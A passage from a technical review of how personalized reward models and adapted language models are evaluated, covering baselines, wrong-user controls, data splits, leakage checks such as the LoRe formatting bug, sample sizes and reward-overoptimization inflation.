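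Eldagla and colleagues accept these limits. They claim only that RBD found no reliable benefit from per-user terms with this representation, type of model and data, not that individual preferences are absent. Many of the recorded disagreements may also be noise, which would leave little room for personalization in either dataset.

### Studies that report a gain for real users

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an untouched 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model fine-tuned on all participants' pooled preferences. The third was fine-tuned on the same preferences and also learned a short vector for each participant. The fourth was an untouched Llama model with the participant's demographics, and in some cases a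 written summary of their preferences, in its prompt.

| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the untouched model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 22.0% | – |
| Participant's details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a vector for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The personalized model led the untouched one by 5.8 points, of which 4.3 came from training on the pool and about 1.5 from adding the individual part. The gain from the individual part was statistically significant for ratings, but narrowly missed significance for the choice of first response after correction for multiple tests. It was not significant for rankings after a longer conversation (p = 0.31). A comparison with only the prompted model would have shown a lead of 9.4 points.

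The prompted model may have been a weak baseline. Its first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the untouched model, and the odds that a participant would choose a response rose 57% with every extra 100 characters. Once length was adjusted for, the prompted model no longer did significantly worse in choices and rankings. The individually fine-tuned model kept its advantage over the untouched model after this adjustment, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that individual tailoring does more than lengthen responses.

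I would be cautious about attributing all of the 1.5 points to the individuals, though.

The personalized and pooled models also had different training objectives, and none of the four models was the personalized model with another participant's vector. Using that vector, or the generic one the model keeps for unknown users, would better isolate the gain from adapting to the individual.

The results for *P-GenRM*, a reward model that infers a user's preferences from past choices before scoring a response, divide similarly. On its PRISM test set, an unmodified 8-billion-parameter LLM picked the preferred response 52.0% of the time, a shared reward model 63.3% and the personalized one 65.3%. Of the 13.3-point total gain, the shared model accounts for 11.2 points and personalization for at most 2.1. On a test set from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, personalization accounts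 for at most 5.5 of the 16.3 points gained. These are upper limits because the personalized model was also trained with a more elaborate procedure, which may have helped regardless of the user. Both test sets were also filtered to keep hard and highly personalizable data, so gains for ordinary users may be smaller.

The same paper includes something close to a wrong-user control. When the model scored PRISM responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. As in the news experiment, this drop is much larger than the lead over the shared model, which was 2.1 points.

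Two other studies with real people use unpersonalized models as the baseline. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 choices, from which the method learned their preferences, and then judged 15 more pairs. They preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred its model's answers to those of unpersonalized models 70% of the time. The method fine-tunes one LLM on over a million synthetic preferences and then puts a few of the user's choices in the prompt.

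Both results are good evidence that people preferred the adapted responses, but neither win rate separates the preferences the volunteers shared from those particular to each of them. If most of them liked more detailed answers, for example, a shared model that gave everyone more detail would also have won more than half the time. A simple control for the second method would be to put another volunteer's choices in the prompt of the same fine-tuned LLM.

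*PRIME* (2025) uses a wrong-user control, replacing both a user's written profile and their LoRA weights with those of another user at four levels of similarity. Every metric falls, and the paper concludes that the method captures individual preferences rather than popular opinion. The graded replacements make this more convincing than a random swap would. But even the most similar user may write about somewhat different topics, and the drop includes any harm from the wrong profile, so it doesn't equal the personalization gain.

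A real dataset doesn't guarantee real preferences, either. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.8% accuracy on Reddit TL;DR, compared with 58.9% for a shared model. In the version of the dataset it used, however, preferences depend on summary length, with a majority of users wanting longer summaries and a minority wanting shorter ones. The 34-point lead is over the right baseline, but the users are artificial. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, the method beat a shared model called PickScore by 2 points when trained on the same version of the data as PickScore, and by 2.5 when trained on a newer one. The two models also differ in design, so even the 2 points may not all come from individual differences.

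### Matching the baseline to the claim

A company that claims its users will like the adapted model more than the current one should use the current model as the baseline. The claim is legitimate even if the entire gain comes from learning what the company's users have in common. But it doesn't justify keeping data on individuals, because one model shared by all users might deliver the same improvement.

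To claim that individual data adds something, a developer needs a shared model trained on the same pooled data, with the same architecture and as much tuning as the personalized one. Turning off the per-user part of a single model, as in RBD, is a convenient way to approximate this. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that would allow a similar approximation for text generation, since only a short vector placed between shared LoRA matrices differs between users. For methods that read a user's history, the equivalent baseline is a model trained without histories, rather than the same model with the history hidden.

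Showing that a model has learned about a particular person requires a wrong-user control as well as a shared baseline. The control should substitute another user with similar topics, and if the product will serve new people, the test should use people who weren't in the training data. To show that training a model per user is worth the expense, the evaluation should compare it with putting the user's own examples in a prompt and account for response length.

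Some developers claim that a minority of users benefits a great deal. The baseline for this kind of claim is a simulation in which all users benefit equally, because the measured effects can be concentrated in a few users even then. On the news task, the tenth of users with the largest measured effects accounted for 51% of the total effect. With only about five test articles per user, Romanova and colleagues found almost the same concentration when they shuffled the results so that every user had the same underlying effect.

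A developer who finds no user-specific gain should add artificial preferences of several strengths to the same data and report the weakest one the method can detect. Without that result, readers can't tell how strong an individual preference the test could have missed.

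## Measuring accuracy on held-out preferences

Most of the gains compared so far are differences in held-out accuracy. To measure such a difference reliably, the evaluator defines the metric, splits the data, averages over users, compares the model with the baseline on the same pairs, and reports an interval for the difference. A bad split usually inflates the gain, and a careless comparison usually makes the gain look more certain than it is.

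### Defining the metric

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the standard definition. For user u with n held-out pairs,

accuracy(u) = (number of pairs with r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻) > 0) / n

where y⁺ is the response the user preferred and y⁻ is the other one. Only the sign of the difference matters, so a model gets full credit for a pair it barely gets right.

The evaluator should decide how to score ties before looking at any results. The formula above counts a tie as an error, which hardly matters for a reward model that outputs long decimals but matters a lot for an LLM that gives whole-number scores. Half credit is fairer, since a coin flip would earn that much on average.

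Accuracy also depends on which pairs are counted. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark of real users' choices that drops PRISM pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. Despite the similar name, it is a different dataset from *Personalized RewardBench*. Users' choices on the dropped pairs are probably the closest to random, so every model looks more accurate without them, and the results aren't comparable with accuracy on all of PRISM.

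### Splitting the data

Suppose Ana ranks four responses to one question, which gives six preference pairs. If the evaluator moves a random fifth of all pairs into the test set, both responses in a test pair will also appear in training pairs 92% of the time. A model trained on Ana's preferences for A over B and B over C can infer that she prefers A to C without learning anything about her tastes.

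This kind of leak inflates the gain as well as the accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a trained model can memorize which response wins for a given prompt, while an untrained baseline cannot. A shared model also benefits, but less than a per-user model if several users judged the same responses and disagreed.

| Split by | What stays out of training | What can still leak | Who the result applies to |
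|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Single pairs | The same responses in other pairs | Nobody in particular |
| Prompt | All responses to the test prompts | Other turns of the same conversation, near-identical prompts | Known users with new questions |
| Time | Everything after a cut-off date | Little, if the date is the same for all users | Known users in the future |
| User | All data from some users | Prompts and responses that the training users also judged | New users |

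Splitting by prompt keeps all the responses to a question on the same side of the train-test split. Eldagla and colleagues split their synthetic data this way, but they split the real conversations by turn, with 20% of turns for tuning and 20% for testing. A split by turn can still leak preferences, because if a chat continues from the response the user preferred, the prompt for the second turn includes that response. Holding out whole conversations avoids this. Bose and colleagues did so on PRISM, training on half of each user's conversations and testing on the rest.

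A random split of conversations also lets a model learn from a choice Ana made in June to predict one she made in May. A deployed model has only earlier choices, so a split by time matches real use most closely. It is also the only split that penalizes a method when tastes or topics drift. *P-GenRM* partly follows time order, since the choices it gives the model as a user's history all come from before the turn under test.

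Splitting by user shows whether a method works for new users. Each new user supplies a few pairs for the model to adapt to, and these should come from different prompts than the test pairs. A method's advantage can be much larger or smaller for new users than for known ones. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the previous best method on Reddit TL;DR by 1.7% for users in the training data and by 36% for new users. Bose and colleagues found the opposite on PRISM, where PAL beat a shared model by 6.8 points for known users (70.8% to 64.0%) but lost to it by 2 points for new users (59.0% to 61.0%). There are doubts about the PRISM figures, discussed below, but if they hold, testing only known users would have shown a clear gain from a method that did worse than the shared model for new users.

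### Averaging over pairs or over users

If a model is right on 70 of Ana's 100 pairs and 5 of Ben's 10, its accuracy is 68% averaged over pairs and 60% averaged over users. The average over pairs mostly reflects heavy users. The average over users weights users equally, but this means Ben's ten noisy pairs count as much as Ana's hundred. The average over users is the better choice for a claim about how well a product serves people, and it is easy to report both.

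The size of a gain can depend on how accuracy is averaged. On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM model scored 65.3% when every pair counted equally, against 63.4% for a 70-billion-parameter shared model. Averaged over persona groups, which range from 18 to 930 samples, the scores were 65.2% and 60.6%, so the lead grew from 1.9 to 4.6 points. A shared model would plausibly do worse on small groups, since large groups dominate its training data. However, the groups come from P-GenRM's own clustering of users, and a different grouping might give a different lead.

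The evaluator's choice of average will tend to favor one of two methods if they weight users differently in training. Bose and colleagues give each user equal weight in the training loss, whereas Eldagla and colleagues pool all pairs, so users count in proportion to their data.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two models choose between the same two responses, they disagree only if exactly one of them is right. All the evidence about which is better therefore comes from the pairs on which they disagree. Let d be the share of such pairs and g the gain. If d is 20% and g is 2 points, only the personalized model is right on 11% of pairs and only the shared model on 9%, so the test has to distinguish those two rates.

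For each pair, the difference between the two models is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is d − g². The number of pairs needed is

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With d = 0.20 and g = 0.02, N is about 3,900.

| Gain to detect | Models disagree on 10% of pairs | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
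| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,250 |

Testing both models on the same pairs takes much less data. If each model had its own test set, detecting an improvement from 64% to 66% would take about 8,900 pairs per model. Comparing accuracies from different papers is therefore a poor way to measure a gain of a few points, even when both papers use PRISM.

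No real user supplies thousands of pairs, so these numbers are for a whole group. If a model gets 9 of Ana's 15 held-out pairs right, her accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 15) = 0.13

or 13 points. A 95% interval runs from about 36% to 80%. An evaluator can say whether users benefit on average, but usually not whether Ana does.

### Pairs from one user are not independent

The formula for N assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same user aren't. If Ana ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D and a model wrongly puts A last, that single mistake makes three of the six pairs wrong. PersonalRewardBench extracts all the pairs from each PRISM turn, so its pairs are related in the same way. Even pairs from different conversations reflect Ana's tastes, so a model that has misjudged them will make repeated errors.

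Survey statisticians account for correlation between pairs from the same user by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per user and ρ is the correlation. Here ρ applies to the difference between the two models. With 15 pairs per user, a correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the requirement by 1.7, from 3,900 pairs (260 users) to about 6,700 (444 users).

A result from Eldagla and colleagues gives some idea of how much dependence between pairs matters. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, the response with more words was preferred 50.8% of the time (reported p = 0.008). If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.19 points and p would be about 0.00002. The reported p fits a standard error of about 0.3 points, so their calculation probably allowed for dependence.

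The simplest way to get a valid confidence interval for the average gain is to treat each user as one observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the users' gains divided by the square root of the number of users. For example, if 260 users have 15 pairs each, all benefit equally, and the models being compared disagree on 20% of pairs, chance alone gives the individual gains a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. The standard error of the average is then 0.7 points, and a measured gain of 2 points has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4. If users differ in how much they benefit, the standard deviation rises and the same formula gives a wider interval. Resampling whole users at random (a bootstrap) gives much the same answer and also works for the average over pairs.

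Published ± figures often leave out the uncertainty that comes from which users are in the test set. *P-GenRM* reports standard errors over five runs, which capture randomness in the model but not in the choice of test users. Bose and colleagues report the standard deviation over 20 random splits, which comes closer to measuring this uncertainty because the users and pairs change from split to split.

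### Choosing the best of many runs

An evaluator who tries many versions of a model and reports the best test score will report a gain even if every version is only as good as the baseline. If any two of 20 such versions disagree on 20% of pairs, then on a test set of 1,000 pairs each version's score varies by about 1 point relative to the others, and the best of the 20 beats their average by about 1.9 points through luck. If the baseline got only one run, the evaluator would measure a false gain of almost 2 points.

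Random initialization can affect accuracy more than the settings being tuned. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned their model, initialization moved accuracy on the tuning data by roughly 3 points either way, while changing the settings moved it by about 0.1. To keep the search from picking whichever setting had the luckiest start, they started every configuration from the same initial values. They chose the settings using only the tuning data, not the test data. The baseline should also get as many tuning runs as the personalized model.

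### One pair per user on PRISM

Rezk and colleagues published two accuracies for the same shared reward model on PRISM, 77.9% in the main text and 64.5% in an appendix. They calculated the first on one test pair from each of 139 users, because their other measurements on each pair took a lot of compute. They calculated the second on every test pair from the same users.

If the true accuracy were 64.5%, accuracy measured on a random sample of 139 pairs would have a standard error of 4.1 points. The 13.4-point gap is 3.3 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in a thousand samples, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

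Sampling chance could explain more of the overall pattern, though. All nine reward models that Rezk and colleagues tested scored higher on the small sample, by 2.9 to 13.4 points and by 8.3 on average. These increases aren't independent, because all the models judged the same pairs, and an easy sample would raise every score. The average increase is about two standard errors, which is unusual but not extraordinary, and the shared model's increase is the largest of the nine. The sample also may not have been random. If it took each user's first pair, for example, and people's opening questions produce more clear-cut choices, every model would score higher. Giving users equal weight probably had little effect, since most supplied a similar number of pairs.

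The 64.5% figure is more believable because Eldagla and colleagues and *P-GenRM* both report 63.3% for a shared model on their own PRISM test sets.

As Rezk and colleagues note, the main conclusion still holds because no personalized model beat the shared one on either set. The shared model led the best personalized model by 3.6 points on the small sample and 1.8 on the full one. If the two models disagree on a fifth of pairs, the standard error of the lead is 3.8 points with 139 pairs. The 139 users supplied about 2,000 pairs, some of which were used to adapt the models, so even the 1.8-point lead is less than two standard errors. The data show no sign of a personalization gain, but they don't show that personalization reduced accuracy.

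### The LoRe formatting error

A held-out set does not protect against a flaw shared by the training and test data. The code released for LoRe had this problem. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for the method on PRISM, against 62.5% for a shared model and 58.0% for an existing reward model without further training. For new users, LoRe beat the shared model by 10 points after seeing fewer than four examples from each.

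Eldagla and colleagues wanted to use LoRe as a baseline and ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released. They describe two problems with it in appendix B of their paper. The more serious one was in the data preparation, where the code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected response as a list. When the program converted the conversation into input for the reward model, the preferred response came out as normal prose, but the rejected one came out with the square brackets, quotation marks and commas that Python uses to print a list.

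A model could therefore pick the preferred response every time by avoiding brackets. This shortcut also worked on the held-out pairs, because the same code had prepared them. It caused the reward directions, which are supposed to represent different tastes, to collapse onto a single direction that detected the formatting. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, there was no rejected response, and the code treated an empty pair of brackets as the rejected text.

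Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and discarded the 151 turns. LoRe's held-out accuracy then fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, which only matched the existing reward model.

The second problem affected a penalty meant to keep LoRe's directions close to the existing reward model's. The code loaded the wrong part of that model, so the penalty pulled the directions toward an arbitrary column of internal weights. Eldagla and colleagues also fixed this, then ran LoRe without the penalty, which was the setting most favorable to LoRe.

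They also contacted Bose and colleagues. By their summary of the private reply, the preprocessing error explains why the published accuracies are higher than the corrected ones. But the published accuracy on PRISM is 71.0%, well short of 98%, and the shared model in the same table scored only 62.5%. A shared model trained on the flawed data should have learned to avoid brackets just as easily. The published experiments therefore probably didn't contain the error in the same form as the released code, and it is unclear how much of the 8.5-point gain the error accounts for.

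Other evidence points to a smaller gain or none. Rezk and colleagues used a different LLM and measured 56.5% accuracy for LoRe on the full PRISM test set, against 64.5% for the shared model. They attribute the poor results of personalized methods in their tests partly to released code that doesn't reproduce published results. LoRe did beat the shared model, 82.6% to 73.7%, on a version of TL;DR in which users had simple two-way style preferences. LoRe therefore seems able to learn individual differences when they are large and simple, so a fault in the method is a less likely explanation for the PRISM result.

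### Cheap tests for leakage

Reading ten pairs as the model receives them, after all formatting, takes a few minutes and would have exposed the brackets. Comparing the accuracy with the noise ceiling is also useful. The only direct evidence on real people suggests a ceiling of roughly 70–80%, so 98% can't come from learning their tastes.

A response-only probe is a small classifier that sees the two responses but not the prompt or the user. It should do a little better than chance, because most people prefer well-written answers. If it does about as well as the personalized model, the label can be predicted from the responses without knowing the user. Rezk and colleagues found this problem while building their dataset of researchers' paper titles. An LLM had written the rejected titles, and simple probes learned to recognize machine-written text, so the team replaced those titles with real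 ones from other papers on similar topics. A shared reward model still reached 85.0% on the new version, and none of the personalized models did better, so the preferred title in most of these pairs can be predicted without knowing anything about the researcher.

A length-only predictor always picks the longer response, or the shorter one if that works better on the training data. On Community Alignment, length is almost no help in predicting preferences. Word count gave 50.8% accuracy and character count gave 49.6%. Length could be a strong predictor on other datasets, such as the version of TL;DR where preferences depend on summary length. A useful variant learns from each user's training pairs whether that person prefers longer responses. If this variant achieves most of the personalization gain, the gain may be real, but a one-line instruction about length would probably produce it too.

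Training on shuffled labels should reduce accuracy to 50%. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each pair's label with a 50% chance, refitted their model and got 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. This test catches the error in LoRe's data only if the evaluator shuffles the labels before formatting the responses. The brackets then follow the shuffled labels, and accuracy stays near 98%. If the evaluator shuffles the labels after formatting, the brackets no longer line up with them, and the flawed data would pass.

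The last check is for pairs in which one response was written for the user under test. Suppose a dataset builder asks an LLM for a response that suits Ana's profile, pairs it with a generic one, and records the tailored response as her choice. A model can then score well on Ana, or any other user, by recognizing tailored text without knowing what that user likes. In a sound dataset, some other users reject the responses Ana prefers. An evaluator can count how often this happens, or train a single model on other users' pairs and see how well it predicts Ana's choices. Eldagla and colleagues avoided the problem by having all their invented users judge the same pool of responses.

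A wrong-user control reveals some of the same faults, but it would not have revealed the LoRe error, because avoiding brackets works equally well with any user's weights.

### Accuracies on PersonalRewardBench

PersonalRewardBench takes its test data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 720 participants in PRISM. *P-GenRM* gives the most complete results on the benchmark. The table shows its results for 8-billion-parameter models, with a pair average.

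| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| LLM judge with a SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Shared reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Shared reward model with a SynthesizeMe prompt | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
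| P-GenRM, average of 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

SynthesizeMe uses an LLM to guess the reasons behind a user's past choices, writes a persona from those reasons, and puts the persona in the prompt with a few examples. P-GenRM infers a new persona and a new set of scoring criteria for each question.

GPO, VPL and PAL, all designed for personalization, scored 5 to 10 points below the shared model, although they beat the LLM judge without user information. SynthesizeMe raised the shared model's score by 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena but made no clear difference on PRISM.

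P-GenRM is the only personalized model in the table that beat the shared model on both datasets. Judging by the group sizes, the PRISM test set has about 7,700 pairs, which is enough to detect a 2-point gain if the two models disagree on 20% of pairs, even after correcting for several pairs per user. At 40% disagreement, the size would be borderline. The Chatbot Arena result is less certain because it comes from only 131 users and each model's standard error between runs is about 2 points. The gain there also shrinks from 5.5 to 2.3 points when both models have 70 billion parameters, because the larger shared model reaches 71.1%.

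The last row averages 16 scorings based on the user's own history and 8 based on similar users' histories. This adds about 3 points, but it isn't a clean measure of personalization, since averaging repeated scores reduces noise in any LLM judge and the shared baseline's scores weren't averaged this way. *P-GenRM* also compared nine combinations of scorings on the benchmark itself. If the headline combination was chosen because it scored best there, its result is somewhat inflated by chance. The inflation is probably small, because 32 scorings from the user's own history alone did nearly as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%.

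The benchmark keeps only hard and highly personalizable data, which is a bigger obstacle to generalizing. If this filter removes the pairs that a generic model already gets right, it lowers the shared model's score and leaves more room for a personalized model to improve on it. The shared model was trained on the unfiltered data.

Most people also supply too few choices for these methods. P-GenRM works from three of a user's earlier choices. With only one, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8%, and with two it was 64.6%, both below the shared model's 67.2%. SynthesizeMe could build prompts for 59% of the PRISM entries in the training data but only 18% of the Chatbot Arena entries, because the remaining users had too little data. PRISM was an organized study, while Chatbot Arena users came and went as they liked, so the 18% figure is probably closer to what a developer would find in an ordinary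 product.

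## Scoring outputs with a per-user reward model

Held-out accuracy tests whether a model can rank responses that already exist. To learn whether an adapted LLM writes better responses, a developer needs a score for new text, and a per-user reward model gives one without any further help from the user. The metric is the average reward of the adapted outputs minus the average reward of the baseline outputs, both under the user's own reward model:

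gain(u) = average over prompts x of [r_u(x, adapted response) − r_u(x, baseline response)]

The calculation takes little enough compute to run on thousands of prompts. But reward scores have different units for different users, and the reward model that scores the outputs is often the same one used to produce them. In that case, most of the measured gain can be noise.

### Putting users on one scale

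Subtracting the baseline's reward removes the reward model's arbitrary zero point, but only if both responses answer the same prompt. Preference pairs never include responses to different prompts, so the zero point can shift between prompts as well as between users.

The scale is harder to fix. In theory, a reward difference of 1 always corresponds to a 73% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring response. In practice, the size of the differences depends on the fit. If a reward model ranks all 15 of Ben's training pairs correctly, doubling every score makes his recorded choices more probable, and so does doubling them again. The scores keep growing until training stops, unless a penalty on large weights limits them. If Ana's choices contradict one another, the best fit keeps her scores small. Rezk and colleagues found that reward models trained with the same algorithm could produce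 rewards of different magnitudes, so they tuned λ, the strength of the reward in guided decoding, separately for each model.

The table shows what this does to an average, using invented numbers.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of baseline responses | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Average reward of adapted responses | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| Raw gain | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Standard deviation of baseline responses to one prompt | 0.5 | 4.0 |
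| Gain in standard deviations | +2.0 | −0.5 |

The average raw gain is negative (−0.5) only because Ben's reward model uses bigger numbers. Dividing each user's gain by the standard deviation of that user's scores for baseline responses gives an average of +0.75. The standard deviation should come from several responses to the same prompt, because the zero point of the scores shifts between prompts.

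This unit is misleading when the baseline LLM writes almost the same answer every time, because the standard deviation is then tiny and a trivial improvement looks large. Averaging the predicted chances of winning (the sigmoid of each reward difference) instead stops a few extreme scores from dominating, but it works only if the rewards were on the right scale to begin with. Counting the prompts on which the adapted response scores higher doesn't depend on the scale, but it ignores how much higher the response scores. None of these methods measures whether Ana cares more than Ben does about getting the response she prefers.

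### How selection inflates the gain

Normalizing doesn't help when the same reward model both chooses and scores the output. Best-of-N selection shows why. Suppose the score of a response is its true value to Ana plus an error,

s = v + e

where v and e are independent, normally distributed and measured from their averages. The correlation between the score and the true value is then

ρ = σ_v / σ_s, with σ_s = √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

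so ρ² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value. If all that is known about a response is its score, the best estimate of its true value is

E[v | s] = ρ² × s

On average, the highest score among N responses is m_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is 1.77 for N = 16. The measured gain is therefore m_N × σ_s, and the true gain is ρ² × m_N × σ_s. For any N, the true gain is a fraction ρ² of the measured gain, or 9% at ρ = 0.3.

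With ρ = 0.3 and σ_v = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 3.3. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raises the score by 5.9 and the true value by 0.53. A perfect selector would raise the true value by 1.77, so the measured gain is more than three times the largest true gain possible. Adding noise to the reward model increases the measured gain and reduces the true gain.

When each gain is expressed in its own standard deviations, the score gains 1.77 and the true value gains 0.53, so the true gain is ρ, or 30%, of the score gain. Because inflation depends on the units, any claim about it has to include them. The ρ² result also assumes that the score is the true value plus an error. A reward model that shrinks uncertain scores toward the average by exactly the right amount would have no inflation, whereas one that has memorized a user's few choices would have inflation closer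 to what the formula predicts.

Held-out accuracy gives a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the user's own. If the scores are normally distributed and the user's choices are always consistent, the model ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Held-out accuracy | Implied ρ | Share of the measured gain that is real (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
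| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

Most personalized reward models tested on PRISM were 56–63% accurate. Their true ρ may be higher than the table implies, because real users contradict themselves, which lowers accuracy. But preference pairs often contain quite different responses, and ranking 16 similar answers from one LLM is probably harder.

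Directly measured correlations are also low. When Zhang and He had reward models choose among titles for research papers, the average correlation with word overlap was 0.24 for the shared model and 0.37 for separate per-user models. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on people's ratings of personalized responses, but the models' scores correlated only modestly with those ratings.

A win rate is even less informative when the reward model that selected the response also judges the comparison. If the baseline is one more random draw from the same LLM, it wins only when it scores highest of all N + 1 draws. The selected response therefore wins N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16. This holds for any reward model that doesn't produce ties, including one that assigns scores at random.

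Researchers knew about this problem before anyone studied it for individual users. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As they optimized an LLM harder against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. In the normal-noise calculation above, the true gain instead keeps growing slowly with N. A decline requires something worse than independent noise, such as a type of bad response that the proxy scores highly because it never learned to detect the flaw.

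Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted distance between the optimized LLM and the original (KL divergence), M is the number of recorded comparisons, and p is the chance that a response in the data is relevant to the current prompt. They tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well (R² from 97% to 99%).

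For best-of-N selection, K is at most ln N, so the data becomes the limiting factor at about 1 + 2pM candidates. If Ana has supplied 15 pairs and a tenth of the responses in them are relevant to her next question, that point is about 4 candidates. This assumes the reward model learns only from Ana. Learning from other users too would add data, but the experiments had only one gold model and didn't cover users who disagree.

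### From ranking to guided decoding

Studies of personalized reward models often report only held-out accuracy. Rezk and colleagues examined how the same reward models affect generated text. They used reward-guided decoding because fine-tuning an LLM for every user would take too much computing and they considered best-of-N selection too slow.

They introduced policy accuracy, a metric halfway between ranking and writing. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that acts, which here is the guided LLM.) For each response in a held-out preference pair, the evaluator adds up the scores that guided decoding would have given its tokens:

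s(y) = sum over tokens of [log π(token) + λ · r(token)]

The pair counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher total. If λ is 0, this tests the LLM's own preferences. The table gives some results for a 1.7-billion-parameter LLM on the version of Reddit TL;DR with simple two-way style preferences.

| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
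| Small separate network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (shared, trained to score single tokens) | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| None (untouched LLM) | – | 64.6% |

LoRe was the only reward model that improved on the unmodified LLM. The separate networks had the second-highest accuracy but made the LLM's ranking almost 10 points worse. PAL had the highest accuracy of the reward models, 87.0%, but can't score single tokens, so it has no policy accuracy.

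Rezk and colleagues summarize the link between held-out accuracy and policy accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that the two metrics rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.31 with the smallest LLM and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones. At 0.08, the reward model with the higher held-out accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in only 54% of pairs. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29.

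These correlations come from only eight or nine methods. If two rankings of eight methods were unrelated, τ would have a standard error of about 0.29, so the results are consistent with either no correlation or a moderate one. The individual reversals are also partly noise. The PRISM comparison used one pair from each of 139 users, so VPL's lead over the shared model with the smallest LLM, 66.4% to 64.5%, amounts to about three pairs. With the two largest LLMs, VPL was slightly behind.

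The formula for guided decoding sums over tokens, but the one for the untouched LLM averages over them. Log-probabilities are negative, so a sum penalizes long responses and an average doesn't. If the experiments followed the formulas as written, some of the difference between the guided and untouched LLMs may come from length. The comparisons among reward models would be less affected.

Even so, a mismatch between the two accuracies isn't surprising, because most of these reward models learned from complete responses and guided decoding uses them to score fragments. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this source of error but point out that GenARM, which learns to score individual tokens, did no better.

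### Titles that the users wrote

Policy accuracy still does not measure what the LLM would write. To test this, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles that lets an evaluator compare a generated title with the researcher's own, without a reward model or a judge. They trained on 485 researchers and tested on 126 others, with about 49 titles each.

Besides word overlap (ROUGE-1), they measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both titles, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words using a language model's internal representations. They also used each reward model to judge whether the titles it guided were better than the unguided LLM's. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter LLM.

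| Method | Held-out accuracy | Win rate under its own reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM (shared) | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
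| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

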